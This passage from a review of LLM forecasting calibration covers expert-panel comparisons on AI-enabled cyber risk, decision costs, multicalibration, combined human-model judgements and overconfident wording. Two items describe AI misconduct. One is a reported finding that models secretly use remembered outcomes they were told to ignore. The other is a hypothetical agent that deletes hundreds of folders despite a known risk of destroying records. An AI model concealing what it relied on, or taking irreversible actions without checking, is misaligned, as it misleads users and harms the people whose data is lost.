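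A separate test is how closely models agree with human experts. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone could develop working malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by an average of 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points.

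GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the closer of the two human panels. The panels were 16.6 points apart, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the other one. When human panels disagree this much, a model can easily be close to one of them, and its closeness doesn't show which panel is right. On one of the five levels, the models gave 51–61% and the human panels 30–39%. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the benchmark task representing that level may have looked harder than it was.

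The personas made little difference. Replacing all five with the same "superforecaster" changed the estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the structure of the discussion matters more than the personas. The model may instead give much the same answer whatever role it plays, as it did when simulating finance executives.

### Human and simulated experts on the same risk

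Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared human and simulated experts on quantities as well as probabilities. Their model of ransomware attacks on small businesses estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine human experts estimated how AI systems at five levels of ability would change each factor, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five experts, made the same estimates in a single round, because further rounds had not significantly changed their quality.

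The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the other factors were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so if three factors are each 55% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

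Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with people only on probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 100%. Two forecasters can differ by a factor of a thousand on the number of attacks, but not on a probability near 50%. Close agreement on probabilities is therefore weak evidence that simulated experts can replace human ones in a risk model that also contains quantities with no upper limit.

The simulated estimates were also less smooth. Each level of ability included everything the AI could do at the levels below it, so the risk should never fall from one level to the next. The simulated experts' estimates sometimes did fall, which is inconsistent whatever the true risk is. The human experts mostly avoided this, perhaps because they saw descriptions of all the levels at once.

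Uncertainty differed too. As the assumed ability of the AI rose, the human experts' combined estimates gave more weight to extreme damage, which is sensible for systems that nobody has yet seen. The simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern. In other scenarios, which only the simulated experts assessed, they sometimes replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one. This can lower the estimated risk even when the most likely value rises. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with this average:

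average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI, an attack most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $21 million, with an average of $5 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely cost to $3 million but gives a range of only $2–4 million, the average falls to $3 million, so overprecision makes AI appear to reduce the damage. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with the AI systems of late 2025 was lower than without AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow ranges and partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

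Murray and colleagues say that the simulated experts resemble the more cautious human ones and may underestimate total risk, but they do not treat the human figures as the truth. One human expert's estimate was a third of the starting figure for a world without AI, and another gave identical estimates for every level of ability. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. There are no data linking benchmark scores to the damage that attackers cause, so nobody can yet say whether the human or the simulated experts were more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

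Some parts of the risk model could be tested sooner. Official bodies and security companies publish yearly figures on attacks and losses, although the data are patchy. Researchers could ask both kinds of expert for 90% intervals for the next year's figures and measure coverage once the figures are published. This would test how well each group judges quantities in the field, but it would not show how much more damage a future AI system would cause.

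## What a calibrated record lets a user conclude

A model that forecasts things with known outcomes can build a record of good calibration. A user can learn from this record how often the model's 90% claims have come true. But the user usually needs to decide something more specific, such as whether to pay for a safety review or trust the model's next answer.

### Choosing an action

Suppose an overrun on a building project costs a city $10 million, and an independent review always prevents one. If the chance of an overrun is 30%, skipping the review has an expected cost of $3 million, so the city should buy a $3 million review when the chance is above 30%. It should buy a $1.5 million review when the chance is above 15%.

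Take the two kinds of project from the Brier score example, which are equally common and overrun 80% and 20% of the time. If the city acts on the stated chances, its average cost per project is:

| Stated chance for the two kinds | Cost with $3 million reviews | Cost with $1.5 million reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | $3.00 million | $1.50 million |
| 90% and 10% | $2.50 million | $1.75 million |
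| 80% and 20% | $2.50 million | $1.50 million |

With $3 million reviews, the overconfident forecaster who says 90% and 10% saves the city $500,000 per project compared with the calibrated one who always says 50%. With $1.5 million reviews, the threshold for buying a review is 15%, which falls between the overconfident forecaster's stated 10% and the true 20%. The city skips reviews it should have bought, and would do better with the calibrated forecaster.

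*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives anyone who acts on a forecast, whatever the costs. "No surprises" means that the average cost matches what the forecasts imply. "No regrets" means that no other way of turning those forecasts into actions would cost less. When a review costs $3 million, the overconfident forecaster fails only the first guarantee, because the forecasts imply a cost of $2 million per project and the city pays $2.5 million. The forecaster who always says 50% meets both guarantees, but the city pays more than it would with the overconfident forecaster.

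The harm from miscalibration therefore depends on the decision. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, prove that when payoffs run from 0 to 1, the largest loss that miscalibration can cause in any decision lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. For the overconfident forecaster, whose error is 0.10, this largest loss is between 1% and 20% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. That range is so wide that a user can't judge how much is at stake from the calibration error alone.

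A decision about a quantity often depends on a quantile. Suppose the city sets money aside for each project, and each idle dollar costs it 10 cents while each dollar of shortfall costs 90 cents. It should then reserve the 90th percentile of the project's cost. One forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with errors that have a standard deviation of $10 million. Another forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of $5 million, but the forecaster states only $4 million, so true costs stay below the stated 90th percentile 85% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, mistakes in the reserve cost the city about $1.75 million per project with the calibrated forecaster and $0.91 million with the overprecise one. Correcting the overprecision would save only about $30,000 more per project.

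Calibration isn't enough for betting either, because a bettor also needs information that the market price doesn't already reflect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that all the selected models were better calibrated than prediction-market prices, but concludes that they still had difficulty making money against the market.

### When errors in two groups cancel

Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for the costs of 100 road repairs and 100 bridges. The ranges contain the true cost for 99 of the repairs and 81 of the bridges, so overall coverage is 90%. An engineer who builds only bridges will see a miss rate of 19%, almost twice the overall rate of 10%. A planner who handles only road repairs will set aside more money than necessary.

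Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a model whose confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated overall could still be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in LifeEval, where models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. For o3, these opposite errors almost cancelled, so its average confidence was 54.1% and its score was 54.2%.

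*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) found that a system for predicting whether AI agents will complete their tasks was well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some subgroups. The overall calibration gap was 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, but three subgroups had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142. Calibration can also differ by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers more than 100 languages, reports that Llama 3 is calibrated only in English.

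### Calibrating within groups

Group-wise calibration, or multicalibration, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups can overlap, since a question can be both about mathematics and at school level. The basic method works like this:

1. For each group and each level of stated confidence, compare the confidence with the share of answers that were right.
2. Find the combination that contributes most to the error, and shift its forecasts to match the observed share.
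3. Repeat until every remaining error is below a chosen limit.

Detommaso and colleagues grouped questions by clustering similar ones or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each. They tested an improved version of their group-wise method on 16 exam subjects. In ethics, it reduced the average squared calibration error from 0.178 to 0.019, roughly equivalent to reducing a typical gap of 42 percentage points to 14. However, a single correction similar to Platt scaling, which ignored the groups, reduced the error to 0.021. The group-wise method did better than that correction in all 16 subjects, but usually by a small margin.

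The main drawback of group-wise calibration is the amount of data it needs. Measuring 90% coverage to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 independent questions. Doing so for ten subjects takes 1,400, and dividing each subject into five ranges of magnitude takes 7,000. Published breakdowns often have far fewer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on social questions, of which there were three, and 0% on science and technology, of which there was one.

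*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves how quickly the amount of data needed grows, in the worst case, as the allowed calibration error shrinks. Halving the error takes about four times as much data if the forecasts only have to be calibrated overall, and about eight times as much if they must also be calibrated within a list of groups that gets longer as the allowed error shrinks. For a fixed list, the factor is again four, but with the simplest method each added group can double the total data needed, because overlapping groups divide the questions into more cells. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that forecasts of several linked quantities can need still more data.

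Even with enough data, the list of groups may omit the one that matters. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) therefore looks for regions of poor calibration without such a list.

### The cases a user selects

Users also create groups when they choose which answers to act on. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers, and 900 of them are right. An engineer acts only on the 100 answers that suggest a cheaper design than she expected, and 60 of those are right. The model is calibrated over all 1,000 answers, but only 60% of the answers she acts on are right.

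In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) work out when a model's answers remain calibrated after a user selects among them. The selected answers remain calibrated if the user chooses only by stated confidence, for example by acting on every answer above 80%, or also uses other information that the model has already taken fully into account. Calibration fails if the user's choice reflects information about the outcome beyond this, as the engineer's expectations did.

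Somani and colleagues measured the effect in a Microsoft advertising system, in which a model estimates the chance that an advertisement is relevant to a search. Across all candidate advertisements, the calibration error was 0.016 in one region and 0.019 in another. Among those that passed the later filters, the same model's error was 0.078 and 0.081. Fitting a correction to the advertisements that passed reduced these errors by 60% and 71%. A planner could do something similar by keeping a separate record of the estimates that led to action.

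### Explanations, understanding, honesty, consistency and safety

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still give false explanations. For example, someone might give the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every morning and say they based it on the behaviour of local birds. Similarly, Li, Wang and colleagues told language models to ignore later events and found that the models can use remembered outcomes without mentioning them.

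Calibration doesn't require understanding either. Hu and Wu describe a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about what will happen next. The forecaster uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and chooses each new forecast partly at random. This works even against an opponent who knows the method and picks the outcomes to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Without the randomness, the opponent could succeed by preventing the event whenever the forecast was above 50% and making it happen otherwise.

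Honesty, in the sense of reporting what one believes, is also separate from calibration. Suppose a consultant gives honest forecasts on 999 questions and lies on one more, about a project that would earn her a commission. The lie can change her calibration error by at most 0.002. The people who gave overly narrow ranges for trivia questions were poorly calibrated but probably sincere.

A calibrated model can also give inconsistent answers when the wording changes. Suppose a model gives overrun chances of 80% and 20% for the city's two kinds of project under one wording, and 50% for both under another. The model is perfectly calibrated under either wording, even though its two estimates for each project differ by 30 percentage points.

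A model can also be consistent without being calibrated. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated predictions by choosing from seven phrases, such as "very likely". The models usually chose the same phrase when the same input was repeated, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the underlying numbers. They were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) finds that some confident wrong answers may be stable under small changes, so getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right.

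Calibration does not make an AI agent's actions safe. An agent might correctly estimate a 2% chance that deleting a folder will destroy the only copy of some records. If it deletes 500 such folders, it will destroy about ten sets of records and still be perfectly calibrated. A safer agent would check for a backup first or ask a person.

### Combining human and model judgements

A user can also combine a model's judgement with a person's. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this on predictions of neuroscience results. Experts saw two versions of a published abstract, one with altered results, picked the one they thought was the original and rated their confidence. The 171 experts gave 503 judgements on 100 abstracts. Three Llama 2 models chose the version to which they assigned the higher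 probability, and the size of the difference served as their confidence. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts.

Yáñez and colleagues combined the judgements with logistic regression:

log-odds that version A is the original = b₀ + b₁ × expert + b₂ × model

Each judge's value is the judge's confidence, positive for choosing A and negative for choosing B. The researchers fitted the weights on the other abstracts. Suppose b₀ is 0 and both weights are 2. If the expert chooses A with confidence 0.9 and the model chooses B with confidence 0.3, the log-odds are 1.2, which gives A a 77% chance.

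An expert and a model together were more accurate than either alone. Adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one to three models, and the overall difference was significant (p < 0.0001). A model also gained more from an expert than from another model, because experts and models tended to find different abstracts difficult. When the formula used only the choices and not the confidence, teams with an expert were no longer significantly better than teams without one (p = 0.36).

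The study describes both the models and the experts as calibrated because their accuracy rose with their confidence. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, the earlier study that collected the data, uses the term the same way. This property is closer to resolution than to calibration, but it is enough for the regression, which learns how much weight to give each judge's confidence. Yáñez and colleagues also deliberately chose models that were only slightly better than the experts. A much stronger model might gain little or nothing from an expert's help.

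A model that is clearly worse than the existing forecasts can still improve them when its forecasts are added to theirs. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, compared four open models with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. The best model's Brier score was 0.095, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score of 0.076 after correction. Adding the models' forecasts still improved the 0.076 score by 3.35%. On 1,173 later questions the gain was similar, but its margin of error included zero.

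For a single model, the combination is:

combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

The weight λ comes from past questions, and is positive if the model's forecasts usually differed from the existing forecast in the direction of the outcome. Suppose a market's forecast is 70% and all four models forecast 55%. Among the 25% of markets and crowds with the least participation, the models' total weight averaged 0.20, which would lower the forecast to 67%. Among the 25% with the most participation, it averaged 0.03, and the forecast would barely change.

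The models' stated confidence was no help in deciding when to defer to them. Tiwari and colleagues measured how well this confidence predicted which questions a model would forecast better than the existing source. The AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than guessing, while a measure based on past results reached 0.68.

Combining forecasts doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament about new ventures. Combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's alone. The study combined forecasts using simple rules such as averaging, without learning weights from past results.

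### Trusting confident language

Users often see a phrase such as "I'm certain" instead of a probability. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer exam questions in five languages and express their certainty in words. Across languages, 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the figure was 49%.

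In a separate experiment, bilingual participants saw difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. The rate was 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. The models hedged more in Japanese, but people were also more willing to rely on hedged answers there.

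If 85% of such answers are right, relying on 65% of them is not obviously excessive, unless looking them up takes very little effort. The same reliance would be excessive for Llama-3.1-8B, but a user can't tell how reliable the model is from strong wording alone. Rathi and colleagues estimate how often someone would rely on a wrong answer by multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate, and get 7% for GPT-4o in English and 12% in Japanese. This assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which the experiment could not check because participants never saw the full answers.

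Some newer models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A user who knew these results could read GPT-5.6-sol's "98%" as roughly 82%, at least on similar questions.

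An overconfident assistant can still be useful. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. But in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy after they saw a model's answer, so assistance may make people's forecasts more accurate while leaving their confidence less well calibrated.

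### What an evaluation should publish

To let users judge whether a model's record applies to their own decisions, an evaluation of numeric forecasts should publish:

- Coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, with the number of independent questions.
- The width of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale if the questions use different units.
- A proper score for the whole forecast, such as the weighted interval score, alongside the score of a simple trend forecast.
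- Results by subject, magnitude and time horizon, with the number of questions in each group.
- Results from specialists who answered the same questions with the same information and format, with the same pooling and correction for both sides.
- The model's training cut-off and the date of each forecast. Tiwari and colleagues required a gap of at least 31 days, though they note that this can't rule out every leak.
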